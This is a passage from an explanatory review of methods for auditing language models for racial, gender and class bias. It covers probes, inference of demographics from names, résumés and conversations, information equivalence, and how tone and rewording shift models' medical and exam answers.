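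### Looking inside the model

A *linear probe* tests for group information without asking the model to guess. The researcher runs texts through the model and records the activations, the numbers that each layer computes. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to separate, say, texts by women from texts by men using a weighted sum of those numbers, and tests it on writers it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the group, even where the model would refuse to guess or would default to White.

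A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A probe might predict gender only by detecting topic, for example because the activations record that the conversation is about recipes, which are more common among women in the training sample. A probe can also miss information that is present in the activations if no weighted sum of them can recover it. Probing also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out GPT-5.2 and other closed models.

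*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used a related shortcut to pick names. The study converted each candidate name into a vector with a text-embedding model, then measured how much closer that vector was to the reference vector for the name's own group than to the one for the next-closest group. For each of five ethnic groups, it kept the 20 most distinctive male names and the 20 most distinctive female names. This method needs no forced choice, but the embedding model may associate names with groups differently from the models under test.

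### Inference from real conversations

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried both methods on real conversations. They asked Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, to pick one option in each of seven demographic categories for every PRISM conversation. They turned its reasoning mode off and did not offer "Unknown" as an option. The scores below amount to the percentage of correct guesses, and the *majority baseline* is the score for always naming the most common group.

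| Category | Kimi K2.6 | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the baseline only for gender and English proficiency. As Llama did with race, it relied on common answers. It often predicted that the user was White, male, under 35, unmarried and a native English speaker, and it never predicted that anyone was 55 or older.

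A model can detect a signal and still score below the majority baseline. Suppose 73 of 100 users are White, and a model correctly identifies 10 of the other 27 but assigns 15 of the White users to a minority group. It gets 68 right, fewer than the 73 it would get by always answering White. Its guesses still carry a signal, because it names a minority group for at least 37 percent of minority users and only 21 percent of White users. Unlike the signal contrast, accuracy penalises a model for guessing minority groups at all when the sample is lopsided.

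Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. Kimi gave no answer for 530 of the 8,011 conversations. These were generally about controversial topics, and people may reveal more about themselves in such conversations than in ones about everyday topics.

The probe results agree with the guesses. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, keeping each participant's conversations in the same data split so that a probe could not succeed by recognising an individual. They scored the probes with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each group and averages the results, so always guessing the largest group scores poorly. The best probes scored about 70 with two groups of equal size, where random guessing would score about 50, and about 40 with all groups included. Most probes beat chance in some of the later layers, so the conversations leave a weak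 trace of the participant's group in the models.

Invented conversations can reveal a user's demographics more clearly than real ones. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which models inferred users' demographics accurately from synthetic chats. A model told to write dialogue for a 60-year-old woman is likely to include cues to her age and gender, while real people asking for haircut advice or help with an email mostly have no reason to signal theirs.

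### Which lines of a résumé give the applicant away

Hiring systems often remove names before a model reads an application, but other details can still reveal ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. They then added lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest one of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two genders. They made five variants of each combination for each résumé, 4,000 in total. When asked to guess, models identified ethnicity with macro F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997 and gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980, where 1 is perfect.

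They then removed the lines one at a time and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess again.

| Lines left on the résumé | Ethnicity (macro F1) | Gender (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages only | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

The languages line alone is enough to reveal ethnicity, but it reveals nothing about gender, which the model inferred from the other three lines. The table doesn't show that the model needs the languages line to infer ethnicity, though, because that line was always removed last. No condition hid an applicant's Malay or Tamil while leaving in details such as volunteering at a mosque or classical Indian dance. A recruiter who deleted only the languages line would probably still leave ethnicity obvious. How much each line appears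 to help the model infer gender also depends on the order of removal.

These scores are close to the highest this kind of cue could produce. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical markers, such as building custom PCs to suggest a man and baking to suggest a woman. Their prompt also told the model to guess from stereotypes and gave a worked example. Real résumés contain more mixed signals. Still, four short lines written to suggest a group revealed far more than whole PRISM conversations, which were not written for that purpose.

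### How a weak signal shrinks a gap

In the additive model of the gap, inference contributes $\beta S$, where $\beta$ is the effect of the inferred group and $S$ is the signal contrast. Suppose that Llama 3.1 8B advised users to see a doctor 10 percentage points less often when it took them to be Black, and that wording made no difference. With the contrasts above, the measured gap would be 9.9 points in an audit that stated the user's race, 1.0 point with the Rosenman names, 0.3 with the Elder and Hayes names, and 0.1 with PRISM conversations, even though the model discriminates equally in all four.

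Small gaps are also much harder to detect. If answers split evenly between yes and no, an audit needs about 400 independent prompts per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 9.9-point gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. It needs about 400,000 to detect the 0.3-point gap. Comparing versions of the same request reduces both numbers, but the second is still roughly a thousand times the first. Tonneau and colleagues had 444,000 healthcare prompts per race for each name list. An ordinary audit with a few thousand prompts would very likely miss the 0.3-point gap and report no difference.

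A null result with names therefore supports the claim that users get similar answers when a name is the only hint of their race. It does not establish equal treatment for users who mention being Black, or whose names the model does recognise as a sign of race.

Signal strength also affects comparisons between attributes. Of the four name attributes in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gender affected the models' choices most, followed by age, popularity and race. First names generally show gender more clearly than race, so this order may partly reflect how well the models could infer each attribute from the names.

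The arithmetic can also overstate the shrinkage, because it leaves out cases where the model leans toward a group too slightly to guess it. If these slight leanings affect the advice, the true contrast for names is larger than 3 points, and a parity result is stronger evidence than it looks. The forced-choice test cannot show whether they do.

### A stronger signal does not always mean a larger gap

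If the inferred group had the same effect for every cue, gaps would grow as the signal contrast grew. The advice studies by Tonneau and colleagues and by Weeber and colleagues roughly fit that pattern, since stated identity produced more differences than names did.

Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *ImplicitBBQ*. They adapted an existing set of questions about pairs of people. Often the text does not contain the answer, and the model should then reply "Unknown". In one item, an old man and a younger man talk about a party, and the model is asked who has trouble remembering things. The implicit version calls them Person A and Person B and mentions A's wrinkles and B's smooth skin. The bias score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when the model's definite answers follow the stereotype, and it gets closer to zero as the model answers "Unknown" more often.

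Across eight open-weight models, the average score on these unanswerable questions was 0.05 when the text stated the group and 0.31 when it only implied the group. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 0.06 to 0.39. Correct "Unknown" answers fell from 87 to 27 percent on average. When Vedula and colleagues replaced the cues with irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, the models answered correctly at least 93 percent of the time, so the extra sentences alone did not cause the drop.

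An implied identity can be a strong signal, which largely reconciles the results. Vedula and colleagues asked 110 people which group each of 140 candidate cues suggested, and kept the 60 on which they largely agreed. "Prays five times a day" points to a Muslim about as clearly as the word "Muslim" does. The implicit version removes only the label. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer when the person was described as "Muslim" or named Mohammed, but gave the stereotyped answer when the person was described as praying five times a day. The name acted like a label in that example, although studies of advice count names as implicit cues.

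Developers train models to be careful around named groups, which may make the models respond more to a group's label than to the group itself. When the text stated where a person came from, some models in ImplicitBBQ overcorrected and tended to choose against the stereotype even though the text contained the right answer, with scores of −0.64 for Mistral 7B and −0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the origin was only implied, scores stayed between 0.01 and 0.07. Adding fairness instructions and five worked examples cut the average implicit score on the unanswerable questions from 0.31 to 0.06, which suggests that the models could avoid stereotyped answers but did not do so unprompted when the cue was implicit. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun et al., 2025) offers the related explanation that, after safety training, models may stop representing race when the text is ambiguous, so their safeguards are never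 triggered.

Bai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*. They had models match names with attribute words or make comparative judgements about people in short scenarios. Models that pass direct tests of fairness still showed stereotyped associations. These tests are indirect mainly because of the task, since a model can readily identify the group from the name without detecting that the task measures bias.

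Differences between tasks explain much of the remaining conflict. In ImplicitBBQ, a cautious model can answer "Unknown" and score zero. It can't do that when a user asks for a yes or no on whether to see a doctor, so extra care about a stated race can only show up as a different answer. A group gap also counts differences in either direction, while a bias score is positive only for stereotypes. Young and Matthews found higher pain ratings for Black patients, which an audit would count as a gap but a stereotype-only score would not count as bias against Black patients.

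ImplicitBBQ provides little evidence about race. Annotators didn't agree enough on any racial cue, so Vedula and colleagues dropped the category. Implicit scores were highest for caste (0.60) and socioeconomic status (0.43), and gender had the lowest average. The pattern was also weaker in the three closed models, which answered a smaller sample of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 0.02 to 0.10, but GPT-5 mini's fell from 0.12 to 0.09 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 0.06 to 0.03.

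The same clear cue can produce very different gaps in different models. Tan and colleagues compared résumés that differed only in the languages line, which revealed ethnicity to Gemini 3 Flash. When each was compared head-to-head with a résumé that had no such line, the spread between the best and worst ethnic groups was 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2 and 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini. Some of this spread may reflect the usefulness of Mandarin at work in Singapore rather than a response to ethnicity. A strong signal lets a model treat groups differently, but the effect of the inferred group evidently varies with the model, the task and the form of the cue. An auditor therefore cannot predict the effect of names by measuring the effect of stated identity and scaling it down.

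## What else does a name tell the model?

Most first names in Tonneau and colleagues' study revealed race only weakly. A name can also suggest a person's class, age, religion or national origin, and the name itself may be rare. If a model responds to any of these, the gap measured between groups includes that response, and the researcher may report it as an effect of race.

### How people read names

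In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) tested how often people associate a name with its intended race. The test used 80 Black and 80 White first names from New York State birth records. Almost every name was labeled with the race of most mothers who chose it. Each of 7,881 online respondents saw 16 of these names, with or without a surname, and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each.

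| | Black names seen as Black (%) | White names seen as White (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No surname | 75.0 | 87.3 |
| Surname common among the same race | 82.5 | 92.4 |
| Surname common among the other race | 66.5 | 67.9 |
| Names from the least educated quarter of mothers | 91.8 | 64.0 |
| Names from the most educated quarter of mothers | 59.5 | 75.7 |

The last two rows average over all surnames. For White names, these include Hispanic surnames, which lower both White figures because they made most respondents think the person was Hispanic.

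Class affects recognition even when two names have the same share of Black mothers. About 92 percent of children named DaQuan have Black mothers, and the share is about the same for Jabari. But only 12.8 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8 percent of those who chose Jabari. In a regression that held the share of Black mothers constant, respondents had 2.8 times the odds of recognising a Black name if it came from the least educated quarter rather than the middle half.

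An auditor who keeps only the most recognisable names will therefore tend to choose Black names from less educated families and White names from better educated ones. This strengthens the racial signal but widens the class difference between the lists. It also leaves out most Black Americans, since only 18.9 percent of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did.

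*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys in which 11,530 respondents judged the education, income or social class of people with 1,000 combinations of first name and surname. Respondents ranked White and Asian names highest, then Black names, then Hispanic names. In one survey that also stated the person's degree, they still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names and the same degree. This difference was much smaller, but still present, when the degree was from an Ivy League university.

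In earlier work, Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from names, and *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) used an audit study to defend the assumption that people respond only to the race a name suggests. These findings do not necessarily conflict with the surveys, because people can associate a name with a class without acting on it. Crabtree and colleagues note that they asked respondents to think about the names, which hiring managers are not asked to do.

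Names also differ in ways unrelated to class. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and found that the ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly suggest an age, and that people are much more likely to think older-sounding names belong to White people than to Black people. The age people infer from a name often differs from the average age of those who have it, so birth records are a poor guide to the age a name suggests.

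### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) give a general account of this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Their main example is a survey that describes a country as "a democracy" or "not a democracy" and asks whether to attack it. The label also changes where respondents think the country is, since many democracies are in Europe. Any difference in their answers may therefore reflect geography as well as democracy.

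*Information equivalence* holds when the versions of a text differ in what they lead people to believe about the intended attribute and in nothing else relevant. Let $Z_i$ be the version that respondent $i$ reads and $B_i$ that person's beliefs about everything in the background. The condition is

$$B_i(Z_i = 1) = B_i(Z_i = 0) \quad \text{for every } i$$

In a name audit, $Z_i$ is the choice between a Black and a White name, and $B_i$ includes beliefs about income, age and religion. Assigning names at random doesn't make the condition hold, because the names themselves cause these beliefs to differ. Dafoe and colleagues expect it to fail whenever readers know which attributes go together in the real world and update their beliefs to match. A language model trained on text in which names, jobs and neighbourhoods occur together has probably learned many of the same associations.

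A name audit is especially vulnerable to whatever else the names convey when they signal race only weakly. In the additive model of the gap, each extra attribute contributes its effect multiplied by its contrast between the arms. With the Elder and Hayes names, Llama 3.1 8B guessed "Black" only 3 percentage points more often for Black names than for White ones. Suppose it also inferred a working-class background 30 points more often for the Black names. A class effect of $200 on the recommended salary would then add $60 to the gap, as much as a race effect of $2,000.

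Crabtree and colleagues describe two positions in the dispute over whether to control for class. If part of racial discrimination consists of assuming that Black people are poor, class is a mediator, and controlling for it would hide some of the discrimination. If the researcher wants the effect of race alone, class is a confounder. With names, class is probably both. A reader may infer a lower income from DaQuan because the name suggests a Black man, and may also infer it directly from the name, as the contrast with Jabari suggests. Only the second inference depends on which Black names the auditor chose.

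Dafoe and colleagues found that stating background facts evened out beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not about others. The salary questions in Tonneau and colleagues' study state the user's education and experience, so a name can change beliefs about class less there than in the healthcare questions, which give only symptoms.

### What the most distinctive names bring in

Tonneau and colleagues' name lists show how selecting names by race can also select for religion and ancestry. The researchers chose the names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. Common names such as Michael score low on this measure because people of many races have them, while names used almost entirely within one White community score very high.

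Fourteen of the 50 names for White men on the Tzioumis list are recognisably Jewish, Greek or Eastern European, including Shlomo, Mordechai, Stavros and Aleksandar. The Rosenman list has seven, such as Yitzchok, Vasilios and Kacper, and its names for White women include Rivky, Gittel and Kalliope. The Elder and Hayes list, which uses people's perceptions of race, has none. Its names for White men are ones like Greg, Todd and Bill.

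The lists of Black names also vary. The Rosenman list includes the West African names Mamadou, Ibrahima and Fatou, while the Elder and Hayes list includes Mohammad, Ahmad and Fatima. The Elder and Hayes list of Black women also has Leticia, Mayra and Noemi. Many readers would think these names were Hispanic, which may be one reason the list signals race weakly. Mattie, Minnie and Horace, from the Tzioumis list, sound several decades older than Tayvion and Janyla, from the Rosenman list. Comparing Horace with Shlomo changes race, religion and perhaps age at once.

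This probably had little effect on Tonneau and colleagues' results, since replies were nearly the same across the three lists even though only two contain these White names. Averaging over many names also dilutes any effect. About 18 of the 100 White names on the Tzioumis list are Jewish, Greek or Eastern European, so if a model recommended a doctor 5 percentage points more often for those names, the White average would rise by 0.9 points. The effect could be larger in an audit that uses only a few names.

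### What models associate with names

*AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models to rate the race, gender, social status and familiarity of the names it uses. All four identified the intended race every time, far more often than models do when a name only accompanies a request. Their ratings of social status differed widely. One model rated 93 percent of the Black names as lower status, while Qwen rated none of them that way. The same names can therefore introduce a large class difference in one model and none in another, so an auditor can't assume that ratings from people or from a different model apply to the model being tested.

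In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, six locally run models tended to choose older and more popular names when filling in a blank. If an audit's Black names are younger-sounding or rarer than its White ones, either preference could look like a racial preference.

### From association to decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether the class associations models have with surnames affect their decisions. The study used 30 Chilean surnames: 10 associated with the elite, 10 common, and 10 rare but with no known link to status. To measure the associations, it had eight models divide 100 probability points among possible outcomes for a person with each surname, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. In a second version, the models could decline to infer anything. The models then scored applications for university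 places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname.

| Model | Extra high-status points, elite over common surnames | Elite surnames for which the model inferred status when free to decline (%) | Effect of an elite surname on the application score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 100 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 100 | 0.002 |
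| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | 0 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 5 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | 0 | −0.034 |

Elite surnames also received more high-status points than the rare ones in all eight models, so the models were not simply treating unusual names as upper-class. Yet the application scores barely changed. For five models, the study ruled out an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to rule out such an effect, and Llama 4 Maverick's small advantage for elite surnames was borderline.

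These near-zero effects are better evidence than the correlation the title refers to. Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated with the effect on scores at 0.20, but with so few models the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. There was also little to predict, since no model showed a substantial effect.

Qwen 3.7 Max scored applications with names lower than nameless ones, by 2.7 points for elite surnames and 3.3 for common ones. The model was mostly reacting to the presence of a name, so comparing only elite surnames with nameless applications would have wrongly suggested a penalty for elite status.

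The applications gave the models explicit evidence on four criteria, which may have left little room for the surname to matter. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) instead studied open-ended advice. The requests were in Spanish and began with "My name is" and a Chilean name. The names covered every combination of gender and association with high or low social class. Across the nine areas of advice, the differences between groups were small and mostly not significant.

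Employment advice was the exception. GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations, and used more hedges, such as "perhaps", and more boosters, such as "definitely", with low-status names. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote more positively to users with low-status names, by 0.37 standard deviations. Qwen 3.6 27B showed no significant difference in positivity, hedges or boosters. Abeliuk and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons across areas, models and measures, so some of these results may be due to chance.

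The surnames Abeliuk and colleagues use to signal class also signal ethnicity. The low-status surnames are mostly Mapuche (an Indigenous people of Chile) or Eastern European, while the high-status ones have Arab, Sephardic Jewish or traditional Chilean elite origins. Each combination of gender and class also has only one first name, so any effect specific to that name is counted as an effect of class. Audits of race that use American names have the reverse problem, because those names can also signal class. Abeliuk and colleagues accept this overlap and argue that researchers should interpret the result as a response to everything the name suggests.

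### Rereading an early name audit

In *What's in a Name?* (2024, revised 2025), Haim, Salinas and Nyarko ran one of the first large name audits of language models. They wrote 42 prompts asking GPT-4 for a number, such as how much to offer for a bicycle that a named person was selling, what salary to offer a candidate, or how likely someone was to win a chess match. They ran each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names, for 168,000 responses. Names associated with White men generally got the best outcomes and those associated with Black women the worst.

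To make race as clear as possible, the experiment used the first names that Gaddis's respondents had most reliably identified as Black or White. It added the surname Washington to the Black names and Becker to the White ones. But Gaddis's results imply that this method also tends to select Black names from less educated families and White names from better educated ones. GPT-4 may therefore have suggested a lower price for DaShawn Washington's bicycle partly because the name is associated with poverty. The experiment did not include Black names associated with higher status, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from class.

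The disparity is still harmful if the model is responding to class. Haim and colleagues say that they measure the effect of names, not race, and they relate it to *disparate impact*, the legal term for an unjustified practice that disadvantages one group even if it never uses race. People named DaShawn would get the worse offer whatever the model inferred. But the audit cannot support the claim that GPT-4 would treat Jabari, or a Black seller named Anthony, the same way.

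The disparities also depended on how much information the prompt contained. Adding a relevant figure, such as the bicycle's estimated value, removed them in most scenarios, while descriptive details sometimes reduced and sometimes increased them. This is consistent with the small effects in the Chilean application study, where the models were also given firm evidence.

### Why researchers still use names

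Crabtree and colleagues do not recommend giving up names, since photographs, recordings and differences in language may convey even more besides race. Names also appear in the systems auditors want to test. Résumés include them, and chatbots may store them to personalise replies, so a test without names would be less realistic. When auditors want to know how such a system treats people with particular names, the measured difference should include the effects of everything those names suggest.

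Researchers can also use Elder and Hayes's ratings to look for Black and White names that people perceive as similar in ways other than race, although such names may signal race less clearly. Swapping one name for another leaves the length, grammar and topic of a request almost unchanged.

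## Do length, reading level, formality and tone change answers on their own?

Rewriting a prompt in a dialect or adding an earlier conversation can change its length, reading level and friendliness, whereas swapping a name does not. These changes can distort an audit if they affect a model's answers even when the request and the user's stated group stay the same. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such changes often affected answers, but rarely in a consistent direction.

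### Scoring a prompt

The *reading grade*, or Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the US school grade a reader needs to follow a text:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Take the prompt "I have had persistent headaches for a week. Is it necessary to see a doctor?" It has 15 words, 2 sentences and 22 syllables, so its grade is

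$$0.39 \times \frac{15}{2} + 11.8 \times \frac{22}{15} - 15.59 \approx 4.6$$

Adding a memory note that gives the user's name as Tyrone, in the format that Tonneau and colleagues used, raises the grade to 7.0, although the request itself is no harder to read. The note and the label that follows it add six words and 11 syllables but no full stop, so they lengthen the first sentence. With Greg in place of Tyrone, the grade is 6.5, because Greg has one syllable fewer. The grade can therefore differ between two groups of names just because one group's names have more syllables.

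Tonneau and colleagues also scored five other features. Length is the number of words. Vocabulary variety is the number of distinct words divided by the total. Syntactic depth is how many layers of nested phrases a parsing program finds in a sentence. They scored sentiment with VADER, a tool that adds up scores for positive and negative words and scales the total to between −1 and 1. They scored politeness using a list of polite expressions. None of these features measures formality, which is how closely a text follows the conventions of careful writing. Formality has no standard formula, and researchers usually rely on human ratings or a trained classifier.

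| Prompt | Reading grade | Words | Vocabulary variety | Syntactic depth | Sentiment | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 6.1 | 42 | 0.85 | 5.01 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Names, three lists | 7.2–7.3 | 48 | 0.83 | 5.02 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Stated identity | 7.7 | 49 | 0.82 | 5.02 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| AAVE | 5.4 | 42 | 0.86 | 4.86 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Conversation, PRISM | 10.6 | 182 | 0.57 | 5.91 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
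| Conversation, Community Alignment | 11.2 | 288 | 0.57 | 6.23 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Earlier conversations raise the average reading grade by 4.5 to 5.1 compared with no cue, names and stated identities raise it by 1.1 to 1.6, and AAVE lowers it by 0.65. The type of cue explains 45 percent of the variance in reading grade. Hardly any of that comes from dialect, since only one prompt in a thousand is in AAVE, so most of it must come from the contrast between long conversations and short notes.

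These averages combine Black-cued and White-cued prompts, so they do not measure the difference between the two arms. AAVE is the only exception. Its comparison arm is the no-cue request, so its change from the baseline is also the difference between the arms.

Several of the scores also depend on one another. Long texts repeat words, which lowers vocabulary variety. VADER adds up its word scores, so a long, mildly cheerful conversation scores close to 1. Much of what the table shows for conversations may therefore come from their length and the chatbot's replies rather than the user's writing.

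The parsing and readability tools were built for standard English, and Tonneau and colleagues warn that their scores may understate the complexity of AAVE. The reading grade also doesn't capture much of what changes in a dialect rewrite. It stays the same when "I have had" becomes "I done had", because both phrases have three words and three syllables. When "I have been bruising easily" becomes "I been bruizin' easy", the sentence's grade falls by about 1.4, mainly because "easy" is shorter than "easily".

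### Rewording a medical message

The most detailed tests of tone and spelling have used medical requests. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) reworded 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit, while trying to keep the clinical facts the same. They used Llama 3 8B to add hesitant or colourful language, and simple scripts to add exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or to change the case of the letters.

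Four models (GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med) answered each version at least three times. Llama 3 8B then labeled whether each reply recommended managing the problem at home, visiting a clinician, or getting a test or referral. Some answers change even when a model is given the same text again, so the researchers subtracted that background rate. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that changed beyond that rate, averaged over the four models.

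| Change to the message | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

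Colourful and hesitant language changed advice about self-care more often than swapping the patient's gender did, although the margins of error overlap. The percentage of answers that changed is not comparable with a difference between group averages, because it counts changes in both directions. If 6 percent of answers go from yes to no and another 6 percent go from no to yes, 12 percent have changed but the average is the same.

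The study also counted changes towards less care separately. Switches to self-care rose by 6.5 percentage points with colourful language, 5.2 with lower case and 3.0 with hesitant language, while typos had no clear effect. These increases do not establish that patients got less care overall, because less stable answers would switch more often in both directions. Gourabathina and colleagues say they aimed to show that answers change, not that any particular rewording reliably pushes them one way.

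Some rewordings also changed more than one feature. Colourful versions were 10 to 15 percent longer than the originals, and hesitant ones were 4 to 6 percent longer. Converting the cancer cases to lowercase moved their average sentiment score from −0.74 to −0.94, although every word stayed the same. A difference in a wording score can therefore come from the scoring tool rather than the text's meaning.

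The same wording can also affect groups differently. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7 percent more errors for female patients than for male patients. Using the same wording in both arms therefore does not always remove its effect on the measured gap between groups.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave 100 cases and their reworded versions to models and to medical students, and concluded that models were more sensitive to gender and style. They used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original predicts the answer to the reworded version, but also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that never changes its answer scores 0.10 if it recommends self-care in 2 percent of cases, while an equally consistent student who recommends it in half of cases scores 0.69. The models almost never recommended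 self-care, so they would have scored low on that question however stable they were.

A later experiment, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by measuring accuracy. Ten physicians judged the original and reworded cases, and the majority view on each original served as the correct answer. GPT-4o reworded the cases, with instructions to add at most one or two hedges or intensifiers per sentence. The paper's headline result is that GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points with colourful language, but this compares different sets of cases, because the baseline includes exam-style cases that were never rewritten for tone.

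The paper also includes a matched comparison of the same cases before and after rewording, limited to those where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. That restriction removed 9 to 27 percent of the tone-rewritten cases, either because the rewrite changed the clinical picture or because physicians' judgements vary. Averaged over two tone changes and two gender changes, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma 27B, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1 32B. The physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points. GPT-4o's accuracy on whether a patient needed a visit fell from 96.0 to 86.6 percent with hesitant wording, one of the larger effects of tone alone.

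This time the models tended to recommend more unnecessary care after rewording, whereas the 2025 study had emphasised reductions in care. The same kind of rewording could increase or decrease the care recommended. When a patient with stomach pain sounded less certain, all five models added a test that the physicians thought unnecessary. When a cancer patient with trouble swallowing sounded less certain, four of the five stopped recommending a visit and tests that the physicians thought necessary. An auditor who knows that one group's prompts sound more hesitant therefore cannot tell which way the wording will bias the gap.

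### Politeness and rudeness

Experiments on politeness usually put a polite or insulting sentence before an exam question and compare the model's accuracy. In the short paper *Mind Your Tone* (2025), GPT-4o answered 80.8 percent of 50 questions correctly with very polite wording and 84.8 percent with very rude wording. When Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the questions for a longer paper with the same title, the difference shrank to 0.4 percentage points, with GPT-4o scoring 82.2 percent for very polite wording and 82.6 percent for very rude wording.

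They then tested four models on 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, adding extreme flattery and threats. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
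| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered accuracy in three models and slightly raised it in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The direction could also depend on the questions, as very rude wording raised Flash Lite's accuracy by 8 points on the original 50 questions but lowered it by 3.9 points on the harder MMLU set. Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's accuracy by 11 points on the MMLU set, although it scored at least 99 percent with every tone on the 50 questions. The drop does not support Dobariya and Kumar's suggestion, based on the 50 questions, that more advanced models are immune to tone.

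For every model except Flash Lite, the significance tests compared ten runs of the same questions, so a significant difference would probably recur with those questions but might not appear with new ones. The 1.3-point advantage of threats for Gemini 2.5 Flash equals between seven and eight questions out of 570.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used a better test, averaging ten runs per question before comparing tones across questions. They gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout 1,446 questions from six subjects. Rudeness significantly reduced accuracy only in some humanities subjects, and only for the GPT and Llama models. When they pooled the subjects within each field, most effects were no longer statistically significant.

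Effects on the quality of written replies may be larger. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, in English, Hindi and Spanish. Polite prompts improved average response quality by up to 11 percent, but the effect varied by model and language.

None of these experiments isolates length or formality. Adding a polite sentence also makes a message longer, and typos or missing capitals are only part of what makes a message informal. The closest evidence on length comes from ImplicitBBQ, where adding irrelevant details did little to reduce accuracy, but those details were much shorter than the conversations used as cues.

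### When a model imitates a group's style

A researcher can ask a model to rewrite a request in the style of a group instead of changing one feature at a time. In *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025), Llama 2 13B rewrote questions as if a White woman, White man, Black woman or Black man had asked them. Each question gave a person's job, education, working hours and similar census details, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. A second model, OpenThinker2 7B, then answered the rewritten questions.

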